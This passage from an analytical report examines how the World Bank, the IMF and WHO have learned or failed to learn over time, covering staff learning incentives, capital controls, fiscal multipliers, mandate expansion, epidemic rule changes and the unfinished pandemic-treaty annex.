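The environmental record covers one subject, on which the Bank faced heavy outside pressure. A broader test is whether it learns routinely from its own projects. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the executive board rather than to management, has studied this repeatedly.

The World Bank's first study (2014), *Learning and Results in World Bank Operations*, combined staff surveys, interviews, focus groups and reviews of project documents. Asked to choose the three actions that would do most to encourage learning in lending, 66 percent of staff chose allotting enough time for it, 57 percent allotting enough budget, and 38 percent giving learning more weight in promotions. Nearly 60 percent agreed that the Bank was committed to learning and sharing knowledge in its lending. So staff mostly believed the Bank meant to learn, but thought that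 pressure to lend crowded learning out. Willi Wapenhans had described the same "approval culture" at the Bank in 1992.

Some of the Bank's attempts to improve learning had done little. The evaluators concluded that the reorganizations of 1987 and 1996 had not significantly changed how staff learned from lending, because neither had addressed the culture or the incentives. The Bank had also created Learning and Innovation Loans, but the evaluators found no more evidence of learning in these than in its other investment loans. Annual performance reviews included a rating for learning and knowledge sharing, but the rating did not appear to distinguish staff who learned more from those who learned less.

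The evaluators planned the World Bank's second study, *Toward a New Learning Strategy* (2015), to examine learning within and between projects in a sample of countries and sectors. They also planned to include the views of borrowers and other development agencies, whereas the first study had looked only from inside the Bank. Among other recommendations, the Group said that salary ratings, promotions and work plans should give real weight to learning.

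Management agreed only partially, saying it already assessed staff on creating and sharing knowledge. According to the World Bank's follow-up record, the Bank then set minimum budgets and time for staff training, revised its project completion reports and trained 582 staff in monitoring and evaluation over two years, against a target of 200. In the 2017 staff survey, the share who said they had enough time for learning rose by six percentage points. The evaluators were still dissatisfied because they saw no evidence that sharing knowledge counted in the overall assessment of staff, and they did not think the new career programs would change the culture.

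That exchange is a small example of the pattern Haas described. Management responded to criticism of its incentives by adding courses, guidance and career tools, all of which it could count, but largely kept the rewards for getting loans approved.

The World Bank's 2025 study, *Learning in World Bank Lending*, covered projects approved between 2014 and 2023. The evaluators reviewed 34 of them in detail (18 closed and 16 active), interviewed their past and current team leaders, and analyzed project documents, peer reviews and staff turnover. They found that staff gather knowledge mostly while designing a project, when there are budgets, required technical studies and formal review meetings. After launch there are usually no such requirements, and staff learn less.

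The project designs draw on a wide range of sources. The World Bank's *Evaluating the Knowledge Bank* used artificial intelligence and text mining to trace 3,102 citations in project documents. The Bank or its current staff had written 41 percent of the cited works, and outsiders, such as governments and UN agencies, had written 59 percent. This looks better than in 2014, when the Bank's evaluators reported that staff made little use of outside sources, but the two findings are not strictly comparable. The earlier one covered the knowledge that staff drew on more generally, whereas a work can be cited without being used.

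At the end of a project, staff write a completion report that is supposed to pass on lessons, but many teams treat it as a formality. They learn far more by talking to colleagues who have worked on similar projects. The evaluators considered these conversations valuable but unreliable, because they depend on knowing the right person and favor stories of success. When the Bank cancels or drops a project, it does not document the lessons at all. This is a serious gap, because one would expect cancelled projects to include some of the most useful mistakes to learn from.

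The Bank's Program-for-Results loans do better. Payments depend on whether the borrower meets agreed indicators, which the Bank and the borrower must check every year. The checks give both sides data and a fixed occasion to discuss what is going wrong. This suggests that staff will learn during a project if the procedures require it, although the sample included only six such loans.

The evaluators' method does not justify their claim that the evidence leaves little room for doubt that weak learning harms projects. They did not try to connect knowledge with project results, and they acknowledged that the harm from weak learning is unmeasured and that the Bank's project ratings cannot separate the effects of weak learning from other causes of failure. The finding that attention drops after the launch is better supported, because it follows from the Bank's written procedures and matches the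 earlier evaluation of environmental supervision.

Changes at the top have not helped. Management has repeatedly started and dropped knowledge strategies, and it closed a central knowledge team. In 2014 it created units called Global Practices to spread expertise between countries, then moved most of their staff to the regions in 2019 and 2020. New knowledge plans followed in 2021 and 2024. Management broadly accepted the 2025 recommendations, which again include building learning into the whole life of a loan.

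### A new mission and a return to nuclear power

The Bank has changed its stated purposes faster than its routines, at least when large shareholders have wanted it to. In October 2022 the United States Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, called on the Bank to produce a plan for taking on global problems such as climate change. In October 2023 the Bank adopted the new aim of a world free of poverty "on a livable planet." But the Bank's evaluators had asked it to make environmental sustainability a core part of its strategy in 2008, fifteen years before it adopted the new aim.

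It is unclear whether lending has followed. In *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?*, Kenny (2025) searched the Bank's portfolio and the economic analysis in recent project documents for signs that climate targets and carbon prices had changed what the Bank financed. He called the evidence "suggestive at best" and saw reasons to doubt that any effect was large. One obstacle is that, under the Bank's country-based model, borrowing governments choose projects that suit their own priorities, which may not match global ones.

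Nuclear power is a clearer case of members changing their position. The Bank had financed only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959, and in 2013 it stated as policy that it would not finance another. In June 2025 its board agreed to lift the ban. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had wanted the change since he took office in 2023, and the United States pressed for it. Banga argued that developing countries would need far more electricity, which was already well known. That month the Bank also signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency to draw on expertise its own staff lacked.

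Dropping a ban is a significant change of rules, but it is weak evidence of learning, since pressure from leading members could account for it. Putting the change into practice will also take much longer than agreeing to it did, because countries take many years to plan and build a reactor.

### Artificial intelligence

By these standards, the Bank's work on AI has so far been adaptation. Its 2024 knowledge plan emphasizes using new technologies to deliver the Bank's expertise to borrowers faster. The Bank's managers want better access to what experienced staff know, and its evaluators advised it to label its documents consistently, partly so that AI models can make better use of them. Banga has also promoted what he calls "small AI," cheap tools that run on ordinary phones and help with particular jobs such as farming or health care. These efforts may all be worthwhile, but they are new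 ways to pursue goals the Bank already had, and none of them requires its economists to revise their account of how poor countries become richer.

Much of the World Bank's lending assumes that roads, power and schooling lead to jobs, and that jobs reduce poverty. AI could well weaken the link between these investments and jobs if it comes to do much of the work that poor countries hoped to sell abroad. The Bank would then have to ask which investments still reduce poverty.

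The World Bank learns mainly when it designs projects, which is a particular handicap with advanced AI. Staff could get excellent technical advice while preparing a loan for an AI-based health service and still find that the systems they chose were outdated before the service opened. Annual checks like those used in Program-for-Results lending would catch this sooner, but a year is a long time when the most capable systems improve within months.

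## How did the IMF change its mind and widen its work?

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their policies. It also reviews every member's economy, in most cases once a year, and calls this surveillance. The Fund changed less than the World Bank on the environment, but that was never its main subject. A fairer test is whether it revised its beliefs about the subjects its economists know best, such as flows of money between countries and the effects of government budgets.

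### From free capital movement to capital controls

Capital controls are taxes, limits or bans on moving money across a border, for example a tax on foreigners who buy a country's government bonds. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, allows members to use them. But by the 1990s the Fund's leaders thought countries should gradually remove them so that savings could flow to their most productive uses.

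In September 1997 a committee of finance ministers and central bankers met in Hong Kong and asked the IMF's board to finish a treaty amendment making the liberalization of capital movements one of the Fund's purposes. The IMF's *Communiqué of the Interim Committee of the Board of Governors* (1997) cited a "very broad consensus" among members. Thailand's currency had collapsed that July, and panic was spreading through East Asia. The committee took this as a reason to strengthen banks and open markets in the right order, but it still wanted the amendment. Two days earlier, in *Asia and the IMF* (1997), the Fund's second-ranking official, Stanley Fischer, had also rejected any delay, arguing that the benefits of liberalization outweighed the potential costs.

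The crisis got much worse over the next few months, and the amendment never won enough support, but the members did not adopt a new view either. In *The IMF's Approach to Capital Account Liberalization*, written for the Independent Evaluation Office, Tan (2015) traced what followed. The IMF had set up the Office in 2001 to assess its work separately from management. In 2005 the Office found no evidence that staff had pressed countries indiscriminately to remove controls, and it found that staff had shown a good deal of sympathy for some countries that used them. But the Fund had no official position, so its advice varied from country to country. When the board discussed the findings, directors who favored open markets feared that a formal position would legitimize controls, and those wary of open markets feared that it would push every country to open up. They left the matter to the staff's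 judgment.

Meanwhile, economists inside and outside the Fund kept testing the old belief. In 2010 Jonathan Ostry and other IMF researchers reported that countries with capital controls in place before the global financial crisis had suffered smaller falls in output. They concluded that controls on inflows were justified in some cases, such as when a country already had adequate reserves and its currency was not undervalued. In 2012 three outside economists combined more than 2,000 regressions from earlier studies and found no robust evidence that financial openness raises growth. Ostry's result was only a correlation, and countries with controls may have differed in other ways, but together the studies made the case for opening every economy look weak.

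The board adopted an "institutional view" in November 2012. According to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2012), directors agreed that no one should presume full liberalization right for all countries at all times. Capital controls could be useful in some circumstances, such as a sudden surge of money into a country, if they were targeted, transparent and temporary and did not replace necessary economic policy changes. A number of directors still considered full liberalization a worthy long-term goal for every country. Brazil's director, quoted in Global Issues' *IMF Shift on Capital Controls Belies "Pro-Liberalisation Bias"* (2012), saw "some progress" but thought the view still lacked balance. Tan judged the consensus fragile.

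Under its 2012 view, the IMF advised countries not to impose controls before a surge or a crisis, when they might do the most good. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Capital Flows* (2020) reported that officials in member countries objected to this advice, and that it seemed to conflict with newer research, including the Fund's own. The board relaxed the rule in March 2022. *Why the IMF is Updating its View on Capital Flows* (Adrian, Gopinath and colleagues, 2022) explained that a country's foreign-currency debt can build up to dangerous levels without any surge, so governments may now restrict some inflows in advance.

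The IMF's *Review of The Institutional View* (2022) described the core premises as unchanged, including the premise that capital flows are desirable. The economist Kevin Gallagher welcomed the revision but regretted that it did not address the need to regulate outflows, or to regulate flows in the countries the money comes from. His comments appeared in *IMF capital control review a missed opportunity to support a just recovery* (2022), published by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank.

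This is better evidence of learning than most of the World Bank's record. The board gave up a specific belief that ministers had nearly written into the treaty, and by 2020 many officials in member countries found the Fund more open to capital controls and more cautious about pushing liberalization. Research also came before the decision. The growing influence of emerging economies may have helped, but the reform that raised their voting shares did not take effect until January 2016. The global crisis probably also helped, by discrediting the idea that open financial markets regulate themselves.

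The Fund took fifteen years after the Asian crisis to reach its 2012 view, and another ten to allow capital controls in advance. Members spent nearly all of that time reaching agreement, since a board decision needs no ratification. The treaty's slow amendment procedure also did some good, because it kept the Fund from locking in a belief that it later gave up. If members had ratified the 1997 amendment, reversing it would have required another one, with the support of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes.

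### Testing the case for budget cuts

The IMF's second change of mind was about austerity, and this time its economists changed their minds much faster. The dispute was about the fiscal multiplier, which measures how much a country's output changes when its government changes spending or taxes. If the multiplier is 0.5, a budget cut worth 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) lowers output by about 0.5 percent.

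The size of the multiplier can determine whether a spending cut lowers or raises a country's debt relative to GDP, at least in the first year. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, and normally collects 40 cents in tax on each euro of output. With a multiplier of 0.5, its debt falls to about 99.7 percent of GDP. With a multiplier of 1.5, output and tax revenue shrink enough that its debt rises to about 101 percent.

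Many European governments began cutting their budgets in 2010, and growth then fell short of forecasts. In January 2013 Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh published *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, which tested whether the cuts explained the shortfall. They reasoned that if forecasters had assumed the right multiplier, their errors should have nothing to do with the size of the planned cuts. They fitted this equation to 26 European economies:

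growth forecast error = α + β × planned budget cut + ε

The forecast error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus the growth that the IMF forecast in spring 2010. The planned cut is the improvement in the budget balance that the IMF forecast at the same time, adjusted for the business cycle and measured as a share of GDP. α is the average error unrelated to cuts, and ε is the part of the error that the equation doesn't explain. If the assumed multiplier was right, β should be zero.

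β came out at about −1.1. For every additional percentage point of GDP in planned cuts, growth was about 1.1 points lower than forecast, and planned cuts accounted for about half of the variation in the errors. The forecasters appeared to have assumed multipliers of about 0.5, which would put the true figure near 1.6. Blanchard and Leigh said only that it was substantially above 1, because the forecasts did not state their multipliers. The link weakened in forecasts for later years, either because the forecasters had learned or because multipliers had fallen.

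One objection is that the countries that planned the largest cuts were also in the worst trouble, and that forecasters had underestimated the trouble rather than the effect of the cuts. When Blanchard and Leigh controlled for government debt and banking stress, the result held. The European Commission still attributed much of the shortfall to rising borrowing costs. The estimate covers only 26 countries in one unusual period, so it can't establish the multiplier in normal times, but it is strong evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic about the cuts.

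The paper gave its authors' views and did not conclude that governments should avoid budget cuts, but the Fund acted on some of its findings. In its June 2013 review of the 2010 loan to Greece, the Fund acknowledged that the program was based on too small a multiplier, and in 2014 its staff published technical guidance on choosing one.

It is much less clear that the terms of IMF loans changed. Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space*, examined more than 55,000 loan conditions and argued that the Fund had reformed its rhetoric more than its lending. However, their records end in 2014, too soon to show much effect from a paper published in 2013. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office returned to budgets in *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025). According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws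 in IMF surveillance*, the office found that the IMF generally advised rich countries to weigh debt against growth, while its advice to poorer ones often put budget cuts first.

That finding concerns surveillance and comes from a critic's summary, and poorer countries may have less room to borrow. Still, it suggests that the new estimate spread unevenly. Forecasters corrected their assumptions in about three years, but there is little evidence that loan negotiators changed their approach as much.

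### Why the staff missed the 2008 crisis

In both cases the Fund revised its beliefs only after a crisis showed they were wrong. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the Independent Evaluation Office examined why staff had not noticed an earlier problem in time. The report covered 2004 to 2007 and drew on IMF documents, interviews and a staff survey.

The documents show how confident the Fund was. In April 2007, a few months before credit markets seized up, its main economic report described the risks to the world economy as lower than six months earlier. The Fund had praised the American and British approach to financial regulation and recommended a similar approach to other rich countries. Raghuram Rajan, its chief economist, had warned in 2005 that new financial products might be making a severe crisis more likely, but the Fund did not include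 his warning in its official message.

The evaluators blamed groupthink first. Most staff were economists with similar training, who believed that markets largely corrected themselves and that a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely. The organization also worked in silos, so specialists in banks and markets had little influence on the economists who wrote country reports and global forecasts. Staff also censored themselves. They told the evaluators that criticizing the largest members' policies could hurt their careers, and that they did not expect management to support them.

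Interviews held after a failure are weak evidence about motives, because people have good reason to say they would have spoken up if allowed. Many central banks and private forecasters missed the crisis too, so the IMF's culture can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for silos and unwarranted optimism is stronger, since it comes from what the Fund published at the time.

Some of the changes that followed were quick. The IMF and the World Bank had run detailed checks of countries' financial systems since 1999, but these were voluntary, and the United States had not agreed to one before the crisis. In 2010 the IMF's board required countries with important financial sectors to have a stability assessment at least every five years. Members agreed to this within about two years of the worst of the crisis, much faster than they settled on a view of capital controls.

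### Widening the mandate without changing the treaty

The treaty provisions on surveillance date from 1978, when an amendment let members choose their own exchange-rate systems and required the Fund to monitor the results. In the mid-2000s members wanted stronger surveillance, but amending the treaty again looked impractical, so the board reinterpreted the existing provisions.

The history chapter of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) describes the two main steps. In 2007 the board gave policy on banks and financial markets the same status as exchange-rate, monetary and budget policy. In 2012 it decided that surveillance would always cover these four subjects, plus any other policy that could significantly affect a country's economic stability or its ability to pay its foreign bills. The Fund calls such a policy "macrocritical."

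Almost any issue can pass this test. Corruption can drain tax revenue, a hurricane can wipe out a small country's exports, and keeping women out of work makes an economy smaller. Between 2018 and 2022 the board approved strategies on governance (mainly corruption), social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. The managing director, who heads the staff, started the process in each case, and the board then shaped the proposals. Most board directors told the evaluators that the managing director and a few member countries with large voting shares had made the main choices.

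Members expanded the IMF's work much more easily than its budget. In 2024 dollars, the Fund spent $1,389 million in its 2003 financial year and $1,376 million in 2023. Staff numbers rose by less than 9 percent over the same period. When management asked for a 9.1 percent budget increase in 2021, the board granted 6 percent and cut the proposed addition for inclusion and gender from $7 million to $2 million. The board had already endorsed and published strategies that assumed more money, so staff had to scale them down.

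The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office described the problem as a trilemma between scope, traction and resources. Scope is the range of subjects the Fund covers. Traction is its influence on governments, which depends on giving good advice and treating countries alike. With a flat budget, adding subjects leaves less time for each one and lowers the quality of the advice. The Fund could maintain quality by dropping subjects, spending more or relying on other organizations' expertise.

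In practice, staff worked longer hours. The Fund aimed to keep average overtime for professional staff to no more than 10 percent, but all five of its regional departments exceeded this every year from 2012 to 2023. Country team leaders also worried that covering more subjects was lowering the quality of their reports. The evidence on quality is weaker than on overtime, because it comes from interviews and a survey that fewer than one in five staff answered. The Fund did not systematically track how much time staff spent on each subject.

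Haas argues that an organization can drop loosely connected tasks without much harm, but the IMF's members struggled to agree on which to drop. The evaluators found that the Fund had not decided that any of the newer subjects had stopped being macrocritical.

Most of the widening is better described as adaptation than as what Haas called learning. The macrocriticality test connects each new subject to the Fund's old purpose, but Haas also required an agreed account of cause and effect. The board approved a broad test without saying how staff should apply it, and staff and directors told the evaluators that the terms were too vague to use well.

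Management responded in the IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the IEO Evaluation* (2025). Under the plan, a 2026 review of surveillance would set priorities for the next five to ten years and principles for how deeply to cover each subject. Staff would then estimate the costs. New guidance on applying the test would follow in 2027, three years after the evaluation and fifteen years after the board adopted the test.

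### Climate work and pressure from the United States

Of its new subjects, the Fund did the most on climate. It adopted a climate strategy in 2021, and in 2022 created a fund that makes cheap long-term loans to countries preparing for climate change and pandemics. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (June 2026) found that members valued this work highly, poor countries most of all. Many staff had felt rushed into the subject without enough expertise, money or planning, though conditions improved.

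The evaluators found that, overall, climate work had not significantly crowded out other work. Their 2024 report had found that the newer subjects sometimes took time from traditional ones, but the two findings can be reconciled because the 2024 report covered all the newer subjects and the 2026 study covered only climate. The evaluators also found that country reports often assessed whether climate was macrocritical only indirectly or by implication, so staff did not always show that the subject met the test for coverage.

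The United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, had by then turned against the climate work. In April 2025 its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of "mission creep" and of spending too much time on climate, gender and social issues. The 2026 evaluation reported that members holding about a third of the IMF's quotas (their financial stakes) wanted less climate work, while most governments wanted at least as much as before. The IMF Executive Board's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2026) reported that a few directors suggested climate might have crowded out core work, while most wanted sustained support for climate work.

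The Fund's management has become more cautious about climate work. Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director, supported the main recommendations but said that climate "should be incorporated only when instrumental to program success," according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). The campaigners Sibaja and Sward argued in *World Bank and IMF's lack of climate action* (2026) that both organizations were retreating under American pressure. The evaluators were milder, but they also warned that the Fund might cut its climate work so far that it lost expertise it had just built.

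The retreat fits the theory that powerful members control the staff, because the US government changed before the Fund's priorities did. It also shows a weakness of widening a mandate by reinterpretation. Members can add a subject without ratifying anything, but a later change of government in a large member can undo much of the work just as easily.

### Artificial intelligence

AI entered the IMF's work in the same way. The evaluators' 2024 report listed it among the subjects staff had taken up beyond the five strategies. In the 2025 plan, the IMF promised to track spending on AI research from the financial year that began that May.

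The IMF's best-known contribution is about jobs. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, estimated that AI could affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in rich countries. They expected AI to raise productivity in roughly half of the exposed jobs in rich countries, and said it could reduce demand for workers in the other half. In another paper that year, IMF staff advised governments to strengthen unemployment insurance and reconsider how they tax capital, but argued against a special tax on AI. In January 2026 IMF researchers reported that about one in ten job postings in advanced economies asked for at least one new skill.

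The Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that the share of automated-trading patent applications with AI content had risen from 19 percent in 2017 to more than half in each year since 2020. It warned that AI could make markets move faster in a crisis and leave many firms dependent on a few AI suppliers. A year later the Fund listed a sudden fall in technology share prices among the main risks to the world economy.

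The IMF had begun working on cyber risk earlier. A 2021 review of its financial-sector checks called for more attention to it, and in 2024 the Fund estimated that the largest losses from cyberattacks on companies had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That estimate comes from past incidents, so it would understate the danger if AI makes attacks much cheaper or more capable.

All of this relies on expertise the IMF already had in labor markets, banking and public finance, but its knowledge of AI comes mostly from outside. The jobs estimate used an index, published by outside researchers in 2021, that links ten uses of AI, such as image recognition, to the abilities each occupation requires. People recruited online had judged those links before ChatGPT existed. The IMF's economists added their own measure of which jobs AI would assist rather than replace, based partly on where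 society would want a human to remain responsible. This was a sensible way to compare countries in 2024, but its assumptions about which abilities AI can affect do not change when a new model can do something the previous one could not.

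## What did the World Health Organization change after each epidemic?

The IMF revised its beliefs after financial crises, which are fairly rare. WHO faces crises more often. Since 2003 it has dealt with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an influenza pandemic, several large Ebola outbreaks and COVID-19, and after most of these its members changed their rules or the organization itself. The main rules are public legal texts, so these changes are easier to date than a shift in IMF lending policy.

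### From a list of diseases to any emergency

Governments first tried to control the spread of disease by ordinary treaty. Between 1851 and the end of the nineteenth century they held ten conferences and negotiated eight conventions, most of which never came into force. To avoid this problem, WHO's founders wrote a constitution that lets its assembly of member states adopt regulations on the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them or file reservations by a set deadline. Some treaties on other subjects use a similar method, called tacit acceptance.

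The assembly first used this power in 1951, and in 1969 it renamed the rules the International Health Regulations. The original rules covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. By 1981, amendments had cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. A country that found a listed disease had to report it, and the regulations set in advance what other countries could do in response at their ports and airports.

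Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but these rules never required governments to report it. Governments also had reasons to hide the diseases they did have to report, since trading partners often responded with bans. If a government kept quiet, WHO had no clear authority to act on information from anyone else.

In May 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a substantial revision of the International Health Regulations. WHO's staff first tried having countries report syndromes, such as acute fever with bleeding, instead of named diseases. After a trial in about twenty countries they dropped this approach and began working on criteria for judging any unusual event. Seven years after the request, governments had not begun to negotiate a text.

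SARS emerged in southern China in November 2002. It was a new disease, so it was not on the list and the regulations did not require China to report it. WHO heard of the outbreak in February 2003, partly through unofficial channels, and issued a global alert in March. The epidemic killed 774 people before health workers contained it that July. While it was still spreading, the assembly allowed WHO's staff to use reports from sources other than governments. Members then negotiated the full revision and adopted it in May 2005. It took effect in June 2007, twelve years after the request but only four after SARS.

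The new regulations replaced the closed list with four questions. Is the event's effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is it likely to spread across borders? Is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox, polio and SARS, must always be reported. WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of outside experts, can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend what countries should do. The regulations also put more weight on containing outbreaks where they start, so they require every country to be able to detect and investigate them.

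This is good evidence of learning. WHO and its members gave up the belief that they could predict which diseases would matter, along with the fixed list and the preset border measures. WHO staff seem to have changed their minds first, since they had dropped the list from their drafts years before SARS. The epidemic persuaded governments to accept what experts had already largely worked out.

Practice changed more slowly. Max Hardiman, who coordinated the revision at WHO, said in 2005 that "almost no country has a perfect system" for detecting outbreaks. The regulations gave countries until 2012 to build one, with extensions. By late 2014 only about a third said they had done so, and WHO mostly had to rely on countries' own reports.

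The opt-out rule explains only a small part of the timetable. Under it, the 2005 regulations did not have to wait for ratification, but members still took ten years to agree on the text and had two more years before it took effect. In 2022 they cut that period to one year for later amendments. The rule also does not help when a member accepts the regulations and ignores them, because WHO cannot impose penalties.

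### Ebola and the emergencies program

The new regulations had been in force for almost seven years when laboratories confirmed Ebola in Guinea in March 2014. Governments reported their cases, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8, when nearly a thousand people had died. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths, according to a comparison of responses to successive Ebola outbreaks on the website Think Global Health (2026).

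An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, reported in July 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. In May and June 2014, experienced staff had warned of a serious crisis, but WHO's leaders either did not receive the warnings or did not act on them. The panel thought that the leaders were reluctant to challenge governments and that WHO, which was used to giving technical advice, had little capacity to run an emergency operation. WHO had also cut its emergency teams when money ran short after the 2008 financial crisis. It was probably also influenced by critics who had accused it of raising the alarm too readily over the 2009 influenza pandemic.

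Members had already set up a contingency fund in 2015 so that WHO could spend money in the first days of an outbreak. In May 2016 they approved a Health Emergencies Programme with its own staff and budget, a single chain of command from headquarters to the country offices, and an independent oversight committee. The program started work that July, a little over two years after the outbreak began. The reform didn't need ratification, and it changed an organization the members paid for rather than giving them new duties. In Haas's terms it was at least partly learning, because it revised WHO's purpose so that advising governments would no longer be enough in an emergency.

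WHO responded quickly to the next large Ebola outbreak, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, with staff in the field and vaccination under way within days. It was slow to declare an emergency because its expert committee concluded several times that the outbreak did not yet meet the legal definition. Think Global Health found that the delay between detection and declaration was the longest of any Ebola outbreak, including 2014's, but the date of a declaration is a poor measure of the response or of whether the reform worked.

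In 2026 the WHO declared an emergency very quickly. On May 15 a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in samples from the northeastern province of Ituri. According to the WHO African Region (2026), the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency the next day. It was the first time a director-general had done so before the expert committee met (WHO, 2026). Tedros also released $3.9 million from the contingency fund within a few days.

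The virus had been spreading for much longer. The Intercept (2026) reported that WHO had issued an alert about a deadly outbreak in Ituri ten days before the laboratory result, but that the samples were not analyzed until May 14. By August the epidemic was the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Tedros said the virus "had a big head start" (Xinhua, *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge*, 2026). In November 2026, WHO reported a total of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

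Blaming WHO's procedures for that toll would be unfair, since Ituri is a war zone and no vaccine or treatment was approved for this species. Still, although WHO cut the time from laboratory confirmation to declaration from more than four months in 2014 to about a day in 2026, this didn't make up for the weeks when nobody knew what the disease was.

### What COVID-19 changed in the rules

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments did little until March 11, when Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called it a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations. The emergency declaration was the only level of alarm the regulations provided for, and it was evidently too weak.

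The assembly adopted amendments on June 1, 2024, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). They added a higher level of emergency, the "pandemic emergency," along with a committee to oversee implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but a few, including the United States, rejected them. In May 2026, Tedros determined that the Ebola epidemic was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

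It is too early to tell whether the new level will work. It is based on the assumption that governments were slow in February 2020 because the alarm was unclear. Many of them may have understood the alarm and hoped that the virus would not reach them, in which case a stronger word won't make much difference. The amendments refined the 2005 concept, so they are closer to adaptation than the revision after SARS was.

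The other response, a pandemic treaty, was more ambitious. Political leaders from all regions called for one in March 2021, according to the *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026) from The Independent Panel, a group that reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19. Negotiators wanted commitments on research, manufacturing and vaccine supply that went well beyond the health regulations, so they chose a conventional treaty, which each country has to ratify. The assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, and WHO called it the first of its kind. It needs sixty ratifications to take effect, but countries can't sign it yet because members postponed the hardest part.

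### The unfinished annex

That part is an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to make tests and vaccines. The countries where new viruses appear are often poor, and want a guarantee that they will get some of these products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines the country could not afford. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, which made poorer countries more suspicious. Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

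Negotiators disagree mostly about when a company or laboratory becomes legally bound. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would link access to a pathogen to enforceable duties from the start. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes the reply from the European Union and other industrialized countries. They argued that binding all users from the earliest stage of research, whatever their purpose, could slow that research, burden small companies and drive users to get pathogens elsewhere.

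A promise to negotiate later does little for a country that will need vaccines quickly, but most laboratories that download a sequence will never sell anything. A contract whose duties increased as a user moved toward a commercial product would partly address both concerns, though it would be harder to write and enforce.

The members had meant to finish the annex for the 2026 assembly, but WHO announced on May 1, 2026, that they needed more time. Later that month the assembly extended the talks until May 2027 and expressly made legally binding contracts with WHO part of the negotiators' task. It also allowed for a special session at the end of 2026 in case they finished early, though Buder reported that negotiators thought that unlikely. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, blamed much of the delay on developed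 countries' reluctance to accept a contract at the moment of access. They wrote for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests.

In July, the African countries and the European Union each proposed a model. The African model would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that provide them, with access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different routes of access for different users. Both included a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample so that anyone could trace where a sequence came from.

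A September round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush. After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs them, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to the Austrian outlet News.at (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that members still aim for May 2027. If they succeed, countries will be able to start signing the treaty more than seven years after the emergency that prompted it.

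New research would do little to speed this up, because nobody in the talks disputes that sharing pathogens quickly saves lives. The members disagree about who should bear the costs, and an expert consensus on causes, which Haas thought made learning possible, does not settle that disagreement.

| Trigger | What changed | Members agreed | In effect | Time from trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
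| SARS alert, March 2003 | Any serious event, instead of listed diseases | May 2005 | June 2007 | 4 years 3 months |
| Ebola confirmed in Guinea, March 2014 | Health Emergencies Programme | May 2016 | July 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | "Pandemic emergency" and other amendments | June 2024 | September 2025 | 5 years 8 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | May 2025, without the annex | Not yet open for signature | Almost 7 years so far |

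### How long WHO took to accept airborne spread

WHO's staff can change its scientific advice without a vote or ratification, so one would expect that advice to change much faster than WHO's rules. The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads is a test of that expectation.

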